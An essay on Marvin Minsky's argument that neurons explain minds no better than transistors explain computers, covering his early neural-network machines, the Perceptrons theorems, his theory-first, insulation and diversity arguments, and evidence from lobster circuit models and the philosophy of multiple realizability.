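# Minsky's criticism of single-neuron neuroscience and the debate over the right level for explaining intelligence

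## Minsky, neurons and levels of explanation

Scientists disagree about where an explanation of intelligence should start. Many neuroscientists work up from the brain's cells, expecting to be able to explain thinking once they know well enough what those cells do. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a mathematician who helped found artificial intelligence, wanted to start with thinking itself and work down. He held that neurons explain a mind no better than transistors explain a computer.

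### Neurons, transistors and levels

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Its branches collect input from other cells, and each input raises or lowers the voltage across its membrane. If the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse called a spike, which lasts about a thousandth of a second, down a long fibre to other cells. Neurons meet at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. According to Medical Xpress (2011), one circuit in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000 neurons, with roughly 10,000 connections per neuron.

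A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, usually made of silicon. A small voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. Engineers wire a few transistors together into a logic gate, whose output is on or off according to a fixed rule. An "and" gate is on only when both its inputs are on, an "or" gate is on when at least one input is on, and a "not" gate is on when its input is off. A program is a list of instructions for a machine full of such gates, and inside the machine each instruction is a pattern of ons and offs. On the computer that John von Neumann's group built in Princeton around 1950, the string 1111001010 meant "clear the accumulator". The accumulator was the register that served as the machine's scratch pad.

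A computer can have several true descriptions at once. Suppose the total in a household budget spreadsheet is 900 dollars too low. One explanation is that the formula adds up rows 2 to 11 and the rent is in row 12. Another would list the voltages on the chip at each nanosecond from when somebody pressed Enter until the wrong total appeared. Both are correct, but nothing in the list of voltages looks like a mistake, because every transistor worked as designed, and a person with only the list would first have to work out which voltages represented the rent. If a faulty memory chip had changed a digit instead, the formula would be fine and the voltages would be the place to look.

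A level of explanation is the kind of parts and processes an explanation refers to. The budget can be explained in terms of formulas and rows, or in terms of transistors and voltages. A mind might be explained in terms of molecules, neurons, populations of neurons, procedures or goals. Which level helps depends largely on what someone wants to know.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about neurons and minds tend to mix three claims. The first, about composition, is that minds are neurons at work, with no extra ingredient. The second, about sufficiency, is that anybody who knew enough about the neurons would thereby understand the mind. The third, about method, is that research should begin with neurons. Minsky and the neuroscientists he criticised agreed about composition. He thought people were machines and often said so.

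Philosophers of biology make nearly the same distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* distinguishes ontological reduction (roughly, what things consist of), methodological reduction (where to investigate) and epistemic reduction (the idea that knowledge about a higher-level domain reduces to knowledge about a lower one). Epistemic reduction does not follow directly from the other two combined, and philosophers of biology have debated it most.

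In practice, too, a researcher can accept one of these claims without the other. One who thinks complete knowledge of the neurons would suffice may still advise starting from psychology, because that knowledge is very far off. Another may start from neurons because electrodes and microscopes are available, without expecting neurons to explain everything. Showing that minds consist of neurons therefore does not yet give a reason to fund one laboratory rather than another.

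Sufficiency is also vague, because "knowing the neurons" might mean knowing how a single cell turns its input into spikes, or knowing all the wiring and the activity of every cell. The biologist Sydney Brenner, whose group mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, had the wider sense in mind. On a 2011 MIT panel, *Brains, Minds and Machines*, where Minsky also spoke, Brenner argued that a scientific theory of a nervous system has to explain how its wiring diagram computes behaviour. Evidence that single cells explain little would not count against Brenner's programme.

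### From crayfish nerves to a learning machine

Minsky studied nerves and neural models for years before he rejected them as a starting point for explaining intelligence. He recorded his recollections over three days in January 2011 for Web of Stories, an online archive of filmed life histories. He was 83 and describing what had happened sixty years earlier, and his dates are inconsistent, but the order of events is clear enough.

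As a Harvard undergraduate in 1948 or 1949, Minsky asked the zoologist John Welsh for a chance to learn about nerves, and Welsh gave him crayfish. Minsky explained in Web of Stories' *Activating a dead crayfish claw* that the claw runs on five nerve fibres, which a student can separate with a needle and a magnifying glass. One fibre makes the claw close, and a smaller one, the inhibitor, makes it open again. Minsky connected the five fibres to five switches with adjustable signals, and after a couple of days he could make the severed claw reach down and pick up a pencil. Working up from the parts was very successful in this case, with only five fibres and a visible job for each.

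Around the same time he came across Nicolas Rashevsky's *Mathematical Biophysics*, and through it a 1943 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts. According to Big Think, McCulloch had noticed that neurons seem to work like logic gates. An idealised neuron fires when the number of active inputs reaches its threshold. If it has two inputs, it computes "and" with a threshold of two and "or" with a threshold of one. A neuron that fires steadily until a signal shuts it off computes "not". Minsky said in *A short history of neural networks* that with those three parts one can build any more complicated machine one can think of.

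The generality of that result bothered Minsky. McCulloch and Pitts had shown how neurons could make up any machine, but not which machine a brain is. In *My early methods for testing neural networks*, Minsky recalled wanting a particular machine that would learn from experience, as animals do. He borrowed ideas about learning from B. F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist who trained animals by rewarding them. Skinner's laboratory was at one end of a basement in Memorial Hall. At the other end were physiological psychologists who, as Minsky unkindly remembered them, studied small pieces of the nervous system with no idea of the whole.

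In the summer of 1951 the psychologist George Miller found a few thousand dollars of military research money, and Minsky and Dean Edmonds, a physics student who was good with electronics, built the machine. They called it SNARC, for stochastic neural-analog reinforcement calculator. It had 40 artificial neurons, some 300 vacuum tubes and the bulk of a grand piano. Web of Stories' *Show and tell*, in which Minsky handles the only unit that survives, gives the mechanism:

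1. Each unit has a volume knob that sets the probability, from zero to one, that a signal coming in will produce a signal going out. The knob is the unit's long-term memory.
2. When a signal gets through, it charges a capacitor, which drains over a few seconds. The charge is the short-term memory of having fired.
3. If the machine does something its operator likes, the operator presses a button and a motor pulls a chain that runs past all 40 knobs.
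4. A magnetic clutch connects the chain to a knob only where the capacitor still holds charge. Units that fired recently become likelier to fire next time, and the more recent the firing, the further the knob turns.

In the maze task, a signal that the builders called a rat started somewhere in the network and had to reach a set finishing point. A panel of lights apparently let them follow it, though a 2019 article in The Scientist described the details of the tracking as unclear. The rats made fewer wrong turns with practice, even though the wiring was random and, Minsky thought, something in the machine was broken nearly all the time. He was pleased that a dead neuron hardly mattered, but this robustness is a problem for anyone hoping to explain such a machine one unit at a time.

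SNARC learned some things and failed to learn others, and after a few experiments Minsky concluded that "this theory wasn't good enough". Without a reward, the machine behaved more or less at random. It could not form a plan, because nothing in it represented what would happen if it turned left.

### From neurons to programs

Minsky tried to repair this in *Theory of Neural-Analog Reinforcement Systems*, the doctoral thesis he finished at Princeton in 1954. Minsky (2011) recalls in *My PhD thesis on learning machines* that it ran to 300 or 400 pages, began with how neurons could carry out logical reasoning, and went on to networks that process streams of data and predict what comes next. He included a second memory that still held the stimulus after the network had responded to it, so that in a new situation the network could search its memory for the likely result of a response before making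 it. The mathematicians were unsure whether any of this was mathematics and asked von Neumann, who answered that if it wasn't yet, it soon would be. Nobody published the thesis, and Minsky believed that nobody had followed it up.

He then spent three years as a Junior Fellow at Harvard, where he was at first still interested in real nervous systems. But, as he put it in *Problems with new theories of psychology*, "you couldn't buy a diagram of how the neurons were connected". No such diagram existed for even a thousand neurons. In 1955 he built an instrument that might help, the confocal microscope, which lights and views a specimen one point at a time so that glow from the surrounding tissue does not blur the picture. Laser versions of it are now standard tools in neuroscience, although Minsky was one of the harshest critics of the field's neuron-first research.

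At the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name, Minsky saw that wiring was only part of the difficulty. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had programmed a simulated network of several hundred neurons, and he brought a cubic foot of paper on which the computer had printed the state of the net. He told Minsky that he was trying to see whether anything was happening and couldn't see anything. No neuroscientist of the day could get a record like this, but Rochester didn't know what to look for. Minsky thought it would be easy to miss self-organisation in such a net even if it took place.

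The decisive push came from Minsky's friend Ray Solomonoff, who was taking a quite different approach to prediction. Solomonoff proposed that the best way to predict what comes next is to find the simplest program that would have produced everything seen so far. (Strictly, he meant the simplest Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936.) No systematic method finds that program, but the proposal defines good prediction without reference to neurons or any other hardware. After that, Minsky recalled in Web of Stories' *Why I changed from bottom-up to top-down thinking*, "I stopped working on neural nets entirely". He thought one first needed a clear idea of what a smart machine should do, then of the machinery that could support it, and only much later would one ask how brain cells might supply that machinery. He dated the change to about 1954 at one point and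 to 1956 or 1957 at another.

Minsky reasoned as an engineer that nobody can design an intelligent machine without a theory of what it is meant to do. He moved easily between this task and the biologist's task of explaining a brain that already exists and works. He may well be right about design, but that does not by itself show that biologists must also start with such a theory.

In 1958 Minsky joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he and John McCarthy started the group that became its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The group's early programs illustrate what working from the top meant. In 1961 Minsky's student James Slagle wrote one that solved freshman calculus problems. Slagle gave it 26 standard integrals and 18 simple procedures, and had it break any problem that was too hard into easier ones. It solved 84 of 86 test problems, about as fast as an MIT freshman.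 One can fully explain how it solved them without mentioning neurons.

### *Perceptrons*

Others had stayed with networks. Frank Rosenblatt, who had attended the Bronx High School of Science with Minsky, built a machine called the Perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. Random wiring connected its 400 photocells to 512 "associator" units, each of which took input from at most 40 photocells. The associators fed the units that gave the answer. Rosenblatt claimed that if any setting of the adjustable connections would let the machine recognise a pattern, a simple correction procedure would find one. Minsky did not believe this at first, but it turned out to be a theorem, and he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. Minsky then turned to the patterns that no setting would let the machine recognise.

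*Perceptrons*, which Minsky published in 1969 with the mathematician Seymour Papert, is largely about that. A perceptron has many small units, each of which takes input from a few points of an image and outputs 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each unit's output by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The smallest example of a failure has two points. Suppose each unit takes input from one point, and the machine should output 1 only when exactly one of the two is lit. Each weight must exceed θ, but their sum must not. With no points lit, the sum is zero and the output must be 0, so θ cannot be negative. Two numbers that are each greater than a nonnegative θ add up to more than θ, so no weights work.

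The general version concerns parity, meaning whether the number of lit points is odd. Suppose an image has n points and each unit takes input from at most k of them. Parity depends only on how many points are lit, not which ones, so Minsky and Papert could average the weights over every rearrangement of the points without changing any answer. The weighted sum then becomes a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of lit points. To get parity right, it must be above the threshold when that number is odd and not above it when the number is even, so it must cross the threshold n times as the number goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k must be at least n, and some unit must take input from the whole image. They proved a related result for connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece, which requires units that take input from more points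 as the image grows.

These theorems are about parts and wholes, which helps explain why they appealed to Minsky. If each unit receives only part of a picture, adding up the units' outputs does not recover certain facts about the whole. But the theorems cover machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A second layer makes the two-point problem easy, because "a or b, and not both" needs only the gates that McCulloch and Pitts had already made from neurons. Minsky and Papert knew this, but they doubted that anyone could train bigger, layered networks to do much. In the expanded edition of 1988, they still predicted that training by small successive corrections would fail on large problems. They were wrong, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are enormous layered networks trained in just that way.

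Even so, Minsky did not dismiss neural networks. He came to think that the perceptron needs so little machinery for what it does, in principle only a couple of molecules and a membrane, that nature had probably used it somewhere, perhaps inside single neurons. In a later essay, *Logical vs. Analogical*, he argued for large systems that manage several kinds of representation together, so that each can make up for the others' weaknesses. His daughter Margaret, who also works in computing, told The Scientist that he had expected neural networks to be one component of a truly intelligent machine.

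## What Minsky said, and the argument behind the transistor comparison

Minsky made most of his criticism of neuroscience in interviews and talks, and he enjoyed provoking people. Before the science journalist John Horgan visited him at MIT in May 1993, a former associate begged Horgan not to exploit this. According to Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, the associate advised him to ask Minsky whether he meant a remark and to leave it out unless he said it three times. That rule is sensible for Minsky's remarks about neurons too, because several of them survive only in other people's copies.

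### The statements and their sources

Minsky gave the fullest short version of the transistor comparison in a filmed interview with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He grants that physicists have done well by studying parts and then combinations of parts, "but you can't understand a computer by knowing how the transistors work", and people who study the brain that way "have it upside down". He argues that they should first develop a theory of how thinking works and then use it to work out what each brain area does, because from the bottom up "you don't know what to look for". These quotations are second-hand, transcribed from the video by the blogger Nikola Danaylov (2014), whose *Kurzweil Interviews Minsky* gives no date for the interview.

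Minsky made the same comparison to Robert Lawrence Kuhn, the host of the television series Closer To Truth. Kuhn recalls in *God, Artificial Intelligence and the Passing of Marvin Minsky* that he interviewed him alone at MIT in 2007, and Closer To Truth's *Minsky’s Society of Mind* quotes the remark. Minsky told Kuhn that neurons and synapses are maybe six levels of organisation below the thoughts a person is aware of. An event at one level, he said, might combine 20 or 50 events at the level below. Taken literally, those numbers mean a single thought combines between 64 million and 15.6 billion events among neurons. He added that nobody could understand level five from knowing everything about how neurons and synapses work.

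Minsky's harshest words are in an interview with the magazine Discover, which the blog post *Marvin Minsky on the Mind, Neuroscience, and AI* quoted on 31 January 2007. "I don't see neuroscience as serious," he said. Neuroscientists know about potassium and calcium channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane, but in his opinion they lack sophisticated psychological ideas.

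Two texts from 2008 give more of the reasoning. One is a talk published in a journal of Terasem, a movement that hopes to extend human life through technology. In it, Minsky (2008) said that even exact knowledge of how neurons work would not help much. He probably gave the talk in 2007, since he mentions that his student Push Singh, who died in 2006, had died the year before. The other text, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?* (Minsky, 2008), consists of his notes for an Avogadro Symposium, headed "080416", presumably for 16 April 2008. It is the closest of these sources to a written statement, though much of it is slide headings. The Web of Stories recordings of January 2011 exist as transcripts.

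Minsky made the transistor comparison to Kurzweil, to Kuhn and to the Terasem audience, so it passes the associate's test. The only source for his remark that neuroscience isn't serious is the Discover interview. But in the same interview he praised Oliver Sacks and V. S. Ramachandran, who studied people with brain injuries, as about the two best thinkers in the field, because they considered alternative theories instead of trying to prove one.

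Minsky gave different reasons for the comparison on different occasions. These are separate arguments about theory, insulation and diversity, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

### Theory first

At Dartmouth, Minsky had watched Rochester search a complete printout of a simulated network without being able to tell whether anything was happening. Somebody with a recording from a real brain would be worse off. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 neurons at once and wants to know which ones work together. There are 499,500 pairs to check, and more than 166 million groups of three. By the usual standard of one chance in twenty, about 25,000 of the pairs would look related by accident. Statisticians can correct for this, but the researcher still would not know whether a surviving pattern has to do with recognising a face or with staying awake. To work that out, the researcher needs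 some idea of what the cells might be doing.

Minsky thought the same about wiring. In Web of Stories' *Inventing the confocal microscope*, he explained that he dropped his plan to map nerve tissue because the nervous system is "such a mess" that nobody could decode the wiring diagram without first having an idea of how the system worked. He applied this even to *C. elegans*, the worm whose nervous system Brenner's group had mapped, but said one might learn something from its diagram if one did separate experiments to see what each neuron does.

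That exception considerably weakens Minsky's argument. As an undergraduate, he had no theory of the crayfish claw, but he found out what the five fibres did by switching them on and watching. Such experiments require a few assumptions, such as that the fibres carry signals and that the claw's movement is worth watching, but not a theory of how crayfish behave. The method may fail when there are billions of cells and no visible movement to watch. In that case, the difficulty would come from the system's size and complexity, and better ways of switching cells on and off would reduce it.

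In the Discover interview, Minsky applied the argument to experiments. He said neuroscientists should pick a phenomenon, form a theory of it, and then design an experiment that would favour one theory over another. "If you don't have two theories, then you can't do an experiment," he said, and he thought they usually didn't have even one. Suppose a cell in a rat's brain fires whenever the rat comes near one corner of its cage. A researcher who only records the cell can keep confirming this for months. One who suspects that the cell might signal either the place or the food there can move the food and test the two theories in an afternoon. The advice is good but too strict as a rule, because somebody had to notice the cell before anyone could have two theories about it, and people often notice such things while looking for something else.

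If Minsky was right that recordings can't be interpreted without a hypothesis about function, researchers need such hypotheses early. His argument doesn't show that they need a finished theory of thinking before they record anything, or that the hypotheses must come from psychology or artificial intelligence, since anatomy can suggest them too. The conclusion is only about method, so a researcher could accept it and still expect the final explanation to be in terms of neurons. David Marr, who studied vision in Minsky's laboratory, made a more careful argument of the same kind.

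Starting at the top also has a problem, which Minsky passed over: many different procedures can do the same job. Slagle's program solved integrals about as well as an MIT freshman, but freshmen may solve them differently. Minsky told Discover that a mind is so complicated that the only way to test a theory of it is to run a simulation. A simulation can show that a theory would work, but finding out whether people work that way requires comparing the simulation with people, by their mistakes and reaction times or by their neurons. An engineer doesn't need that comparison, and Minsky did tell Discover that *The Emotion Machine*, his book about the human mind, was really a plan for building a machine.

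### Insulation

Unlike the theory-first argument, which would apply to any complicated machine, the insulation argument depends on a particular fact about computers. Minsky told the Terasem audience that physicists know exactly why the arsenic and phosphorus in a transistor make it an amplifier, and that engineers know exactly why computers don't depend on this. Engineers connect two transistors to make a flip-flop, "which is either on or off", and after that the properties of the individual transistors don't matter.

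A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, which is either on or off. Engineers can build a simple one from two "nor" gates, A and B, each of which is on only when all its inputs are off. The output of each gate feeds an input of the other. Each gate also has an input from outside the circuit, a reset wire for A and a set wire for B. The output of A is the stored bit.

When the set wire comes on, B has an input that is on, so B goes off. That leaves both of A's inputs off, so A goes on. When the set wire goes off again, A is still on and feeding B, so B stays off, which keeps A on. The pair holds this state as long as it has power. Resetting works the same way with the two gates exchanged.

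| Set wire | Reset wire | The stored bit |
|---|---|---|
| on | off | goes on, whatever it was before |
| off | on | goes off, whatever it was before |
| off | off | stays as it was |
| on | on | both gates are off; designers forbid this input |

On and off are ranges of voltage, which is why the transistors' details can be ignored. In the 5-volt chips known as TTL, which engineers have used since the 1960s, a gate has to accept any input below 0.8 volts as off and any input above 2.0 volts as on. The signal it puts out has to be cleaner than that, at most 0.4 volts for off and at least 2.4 volts for on.

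If A is off, at 0.2 volts, and interference lifts it to 0.7, it is still below 0.8, so B stays on, at perhaps 3.4 volts. Since B feeds A, A's output drops back to 0.2 as soon as the interference ends. On another chip, where the silicon came out slightly different, A might rest at 0.3 volts and B at 3.1, but the stored bit and every program that uses it would be the same. Without this correction, small errors would accumulate. If 100 stages in a row each raised the voltage by one percent, the final voltage would be 2.7 times what it should be.

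One limit of this protection is the forbidden input in the table. If both wires come on and then go off at the same instant, both gates begin to switch on, and the faster one shuts the other off. The stored bit then depends on tiny differences between transistors. Transistors also determine how fast the flip-flop can switch and how much heat it gives off, and a broken one can stop it from working. Engineers design their machines carefully to stay within the safe range. We would have to study brains, not computers, to find out whether evolution did anything similar.

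Minsky thought evolution would favour animals whose parts were largely separate. If the parts interacted too much, he wrote in the symposium notes, each mutation would have too many bad side effects and evolution would slow down. He gave this as the reason complex animals consist mainly of separate organs. He saw the same principle in nerve fibres, which he compared to coaxial cables that keep out most other signals and chemicals. He told Kuhn that insulation might matter even more than connections, since a brain with too many connections would have a "big traffic jam".

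Minsky proposed the cortical column, a small cluster of cells that runs through the thickness of the cortex, as the brain's equivalent of the flip-flop. He estimated that a column has a few hundred or a thousand cells. He thought columns could hold something steady for a while without any lasting change in the connections between cells, which would give people reliable short-term memories. He told the Terasem audience that columns shield higher thinking from the simple learning found in jellyfish and sea anemones. In the notes he labelled this a conjecture. Below it he pasted a 2003 summary in which the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle reported that columns differ in size by no more than a factor of two between brains whose surface areas differ a thousandfold. A standard component would have a consistent size like this, but many parts of an animal's body stay roughly the same size without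 storing bits.

If the conjecture is right, many facts about neurons have no bearing on what a person thinks. Two brains could differ in their channels and chemicals and still go through the same column states, just as two different chips can run the same spreadsheet. Minsky knew that he disagreed sharply with neuroscientists. They say that the chemicals are important, he said, "and we say they are not". He expected the next generation of students to resolve the conflict.

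Even so, the conjecture would not make the study of neurons pointless. Researchers would have to examine the cells inside columns to discover that columns are the units and what their states are. After that, insulation would make working upwards easier, because they could ignore the cells and study how the columns connect. But they would still be far from explaining the mind. A flip-flop stores a bit of a spreadsheet in the same way as a bit of a chess game, so someone who understood flip-flops perfectly would still not know which program the machine was running.

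### Diversity

Minsky liked to tell people to look at the index of a big book on neurology. In Web of Stories' *The strange history of neuroscience*, he says they would find perhaps 200 or more named parts of the brain that seem to have different functions, such as language, vision, hearing and planning movements. His count varied, from several hundred "sub-organs" in *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase* (Minsky, 1998), an interview for the website Edge, to 400 in his talk to the Terasem audience. He concluded that nothing like "three laws or seven laws" could describe what a brain does, and said psychologists who hoped to find such laws were suffering from "Physics Envy".

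He tried to support this with evolution, arguing that because the brain uses about twenty percent of a person's calories, natural selection should have removed any centre that wasn't needed. He said that if one kind of creature is two percent more efficient than another, the less efficient kind will be gone after a hundred generations. A hundred generations is too few. If being two percent more efficient means leaving two percent more offspring, the ratio between the two kinds grows only about sevenfold in that time. Starting from equal numbers, the less efficient kind would still make up about an eighth of the population. His point holds over several hundred generations, and evolution has had far more than that.

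Minsky thought all these centres would make a person resourceful. A person can think of a telephone as a dumbbell-shaped object, as something to talk into, as a means of reaching somebody far away or as something that costs money. If one way of thinking leads nowhere, the person switches to another. He had seen the value of this at MIT in the 1960s, when his group tried to get a computer to find toy blocks in a camera picture. He told WGBH, Boston's public broadcaster, in about 1990 that one program might find three blocks out of ten, and another, based on a different idea, would find different ones. He and Papert decided to stop looking for one very good program and to manage ten fairly good ones. His book *The Society of Mind* grew out of that idea.

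Minsky's friends in neuroscience answered that all areas of the brain have almost the same structure and differ only in their location and connections. He replied that one could also say all people are almost the same, because they are all between four and eight feet tall and weigh between 50 and 500 pounds. The friends had a better case than this reply suggests. Two hundred functions don't require two hundred mechanisms. A single kind of flip-flop serves every program on a computer, and Minsky himself conjectured that the cortex has a similar standard part. If the parts are alike and the wiring differs, the friends are right about the parts, and Minsky is right that the parts alone don't explain why one area handles language and another handles sight. Mountcastle's summary falls somewhere between the two views, describing considerable similarity between areas but not identical internal operations.

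Minsky also underestimated what uniform machinery can do. He told Discover that a neural network can't do logical reasoning, but later networks do it well.

If the brain does contain several hundred different mechanisms, though, a short list of laws would leave most of the interesting facts unexplained. Natural selection is a short theory that covers every organ in the body, but it doesn't explain how a kidney works. Minsky made a very similar point, writing that general laws apply to everything and "for that very reason, they can rarely explain anything in particular". The passage appears in ISSS's *Instance Specification Levels (Minsky)*, a page of quotations from a society for systems science.

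This objection applies to theories that explain the mind with one or a few principles, at any level. Minsky aimed it at neuroscientists who expect one circuit to explain the whole cortex, psychologists with three laws of learning, and AI researchers with a single all-purpose method. An anatomist who planned to study the 400 centres one at a time, cell by cell, could accept it. Minsky seems to have approved of the search for what the centres do. He said that tens of thousands of neuroscientists were trying to find this out, and he only wished they would read his book first so that they'd have a better idea of what to look for.

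The theory-first and diversity arguments do not depend on insulation. If brains had none, so that every chemical detail of every neuron affected what a person thinks, recordings would be even harder to interpret without a theory, and there would still be hundreds of specialised areas to explain. Proving that neurons are nothing like transistors would therefore answer only the insulation argument.

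### What Minsky wanted from neuroscience

Minsky thought the mind could be reduced to the brain, though someone who knew only the transistor remark might think otherwise. When Kuhn suggested that it could not be, Minsky disagreed. "Nothing is irreducible," he says in the transcript of a conversation for Closer To Truth. He says the reduction takes thousands of steps, and that philosophers who call it impossible have given up after about three. He compares it to explaining a car engine. The running of the engine is not a physical part, but it is not mysterious either, because it consists of pistons, a crankshaft and a spark plug acting on each other in a cycle.

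This is hard to reconcile with his other remark to Kuhn, that a person who knew everything about how neurons work still couldn't understand level five. In the ISSS collection, however, Minsky wrote that understanding how each of a brain's billions of cells works separately would not explain how the brain works as a whole, because the "laws of thought" depend also on how the cells are connected. So he denied that knowledge of single cells is enough, but not that a complete account of the cells, the connections and all the levels in between would explain a mind.

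In the WGBH interview he used the transistor comparison for almost the opposite purpose. He was arguing with people who say the brain is quite unlike a computer because it is soft and warm. He said they had missed the important feature, that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, which made nerve cells "the closest thing in the universe to the transistors and gates of a computer". He thought it was bad luck that brain cells are so small and die so quickly, which made the brain hard to study. If a brain were a thousand times larger, he said, people could crawl around inside it and attach clip leads. He expected that within ten or twenty years instruments would show how brain cells work, "and it won't be so hard after that". He was much less hopeful by the Terasem talk, when most of the twenty years had passed.

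Minsky's views on wiring changed less than they seem to have. On 24 April 1994 he wrote to an internet newsgroup on evolution to call for a large project to trace a few billion fibres through one human brain and those of another primate or two. He complained that neuroscientists had plenty of data from isolated electrodes, but that he could not find a complete wiring diagram of even a single cortical column, and he asked how anyone could understand such a machine without one. He wanted the field to demand a database of every cell body, axon (the long output fibre) and dendritic branch (the input fibres) in a core of cortex one millimetre square, from top to bottom. He reprinted the message in his 2008 notes, so he evidently still stood by it.

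Three years later he told Web of Stories that nobody could decode such a diagram without an idea of how the system works. The two statements are compatible if a map is necessary but not enough, and he had said roughly that before. *Memoir on Inventing the Confocal Scanning Microscope* (Minsky, 1988) describes how, as a student, he had hoped to work out what the brain's components do from what the circuits do and how their parts connect. When he turned to large-scale mental processes in the 1950s, he still meant to combine both approaches and "close in on the problem from two directions". He similarly told WGBH that the way to build intelligent machines was to start in the middle, with some simple use of language, and work both ways. In practice he left the bottom-up work to others. In 2025, nine years after his death, a team of more than 150 people finished a map very like the one he had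 asked for. It covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and includes the neurons' electrical activity as well as their connections (Allen Institute, *Attempting the impossible*).

In the Edge interview, Minsky also predicted that in another 20 or 50 years people would be able to put on a cap that shows what every neuron in their brain is doing. He thought the wearer couldn't make sense of so much detail until the cap also had a "semantic personalizer" to translate the activity into that person's own ways of representing things. He didn't explain where the translator would come from. Someone with a theory of thinking might design it. Or an engineer might record the wearer's neurons for months, along with everything she saw, said and did, and have a computer learn how the two correspond. That could produce a working translator before anybody had a theory of thinking, and the theory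 might then come from studying the translator.

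## Whether a neuron can be treated like a transistor

Biologists can test the premise of Minsky's insulation argument. If a brain's function is insulated from the details of its cells, those details should be able to vary, within limits, without changing the function. This doesn't require neurons to be as simple as transistors, because a complicated part can be insulated too. A pocket calculator contains thousands of transistors, but a shopkeeper can add up a bill on it without knowing about any of them.

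### All-or-none spikes

The spike is the feature of single neurons that best fits Minsky's comparison. Once a neuron passes its threshold, the spike reaches nearly the same height whether the input was just strong enough or much stronger. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues measured this in slices of human cortex removed during surgery for epilepsy and tumours (*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, 2020). As a spike travels, each stretch of fibre sets off the next at full height, so the signal doesn't fade. A flip-flop corrects its voltage in a similar way.

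The protection ends at the synapse, where the spike becomes a graded voltage whose size depends on how much chemical the synapse releases and on the channels in the receiving membrane. Spike timing is also unprotected. On most chips a clock makes the gates switch in step, while a neuron can fire at any moment. If exact timing affects the receiving cells, anything that delays a spike by a millisecond changes the signal, and a change of temperature can cause such a delay.

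### Twenty million lobster circuits

Lobsters and crabs have a small cluster of nerve cells, the stomatogastric ganglion, that drives the muscles of the stomach. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order, about every second and a half. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set its cells and synapses to produce this rhythm.

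They reduced the circuit to three model cells, a pacemaker and two followers. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of one follower and six of the other. The versions differed in how many ion channels of each kind they had. Seven inhibitory synapses linked the cells. Four synapses could each take five strengths, from zero to strong enough to practically fix the receiving cell's voltage, and the other three could each take six. That makes 150 combinations of cells and 135,000 combinations of synapses, or 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating and sorting them took several months.

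Prinz and colleagues then compared the simulated rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measurements, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. A circuit passed if all 15 were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages.

| Model circuits | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Cells burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measurements within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

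All 150 combinations of cells could produce a rhythm that passed, given suitable synapses. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the tested range. The seventh, a synapse between the two followers, was almost always weak in the circuits that passed, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues also picked out 633 circuits whose rhythms matched a chosen rhythm to within ten percent on every measurement. Even among these, most synapses varied over the whole range.

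These are simulations, and Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether a database of models can settle how animals build their circuits. Living animals do vary, though. Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that experiments on the ganglion have found two- to sixfold variation in many of the properties that matter to the rhythm.

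Minsky could fairly have cited this as insulation, since different parts produce the same rhythm, but it is a different kind of insulation from a flip-flop's. Any gate on a chip that meets the specification works with any other that does, whereas almost 98 percent of the combinations in the lobster model failed. Some failures were to be expected, because the tested range was wide enough to include missing synapses. But circuits with identical synapses also produced very different rhythms when their cells differed. An unusually strong synapse may do no harm if something else in the same circuit compensates for it. Prinz and colleagues suggest that animals may regulate the rhythm and let the parts vary.

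A biologist can ignore the neurons' ion channels when describing what all lobsters' rhythms have in common, but must account for them when predicting what will happen if a drug halves the strength of one synapse in a particular lobster.

### Octopuses, money and multiple realizability

Philosophers had made the general point long before. In *Psychological Predicates*, Hilary Putnam (1967) argued against the theory that each mental state is one particular physical state of the brain. The theory requires a hungry octopus and a hungry mammal to be in the same physical and chemical state, which he considered very unlikely because their nervous systems are so different. A single counterexample would refute the theory. Philosophers now use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that different physical arrangements can carry the same mental or computational state.

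In *Special Sciences*, Jerry Fodor (1974) extended the argument from minds to whole sciences. Economists have laws about money, which has taken the form of metal coins, paper notes and strings of shells. Every payment is a physical event, but a physicist's description of all payments would be an endless list of things with nothing physical in common. Fodor concluded that economics can have its own laws even though it deals only with physical things, and he thought the same was true of psychology.

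William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, replied that philosophers had reached this result by describing minds broadly and brains in fine detail. An octopus and a person share the same state of hunger only if one ignores how differently they look for food and eat it. If one ignores as much about their brains, the brains may count as the same too. They added that neuroscientists routinely treat areas in different brains as the same area. Much of what people know about human vision began with research on monkeys, which would make little sense if each species' brain handled vision in its own way.

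Prinz and colleagues described the lobster rhythm in fine detail, and the circuits that produced it still differed greatly in their channels and synapses, so Bechtel and Mundale's objection doesn't account for that variation. But all of these circuits had the same three types of cell and drew their connections from the same plan. Described at that coarser level, they shared essentially one arrangement, as Bechtel and Mundale would expect.

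Artificial networks are a more extreme case. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, note that the units in these networks leave out most of what biological neurons can do, including spikes. Such networks can now write programs and prove theorems, so a machine evidently doesn't need spikes to do these things. Human brains may still depend on the details that the networks lack.

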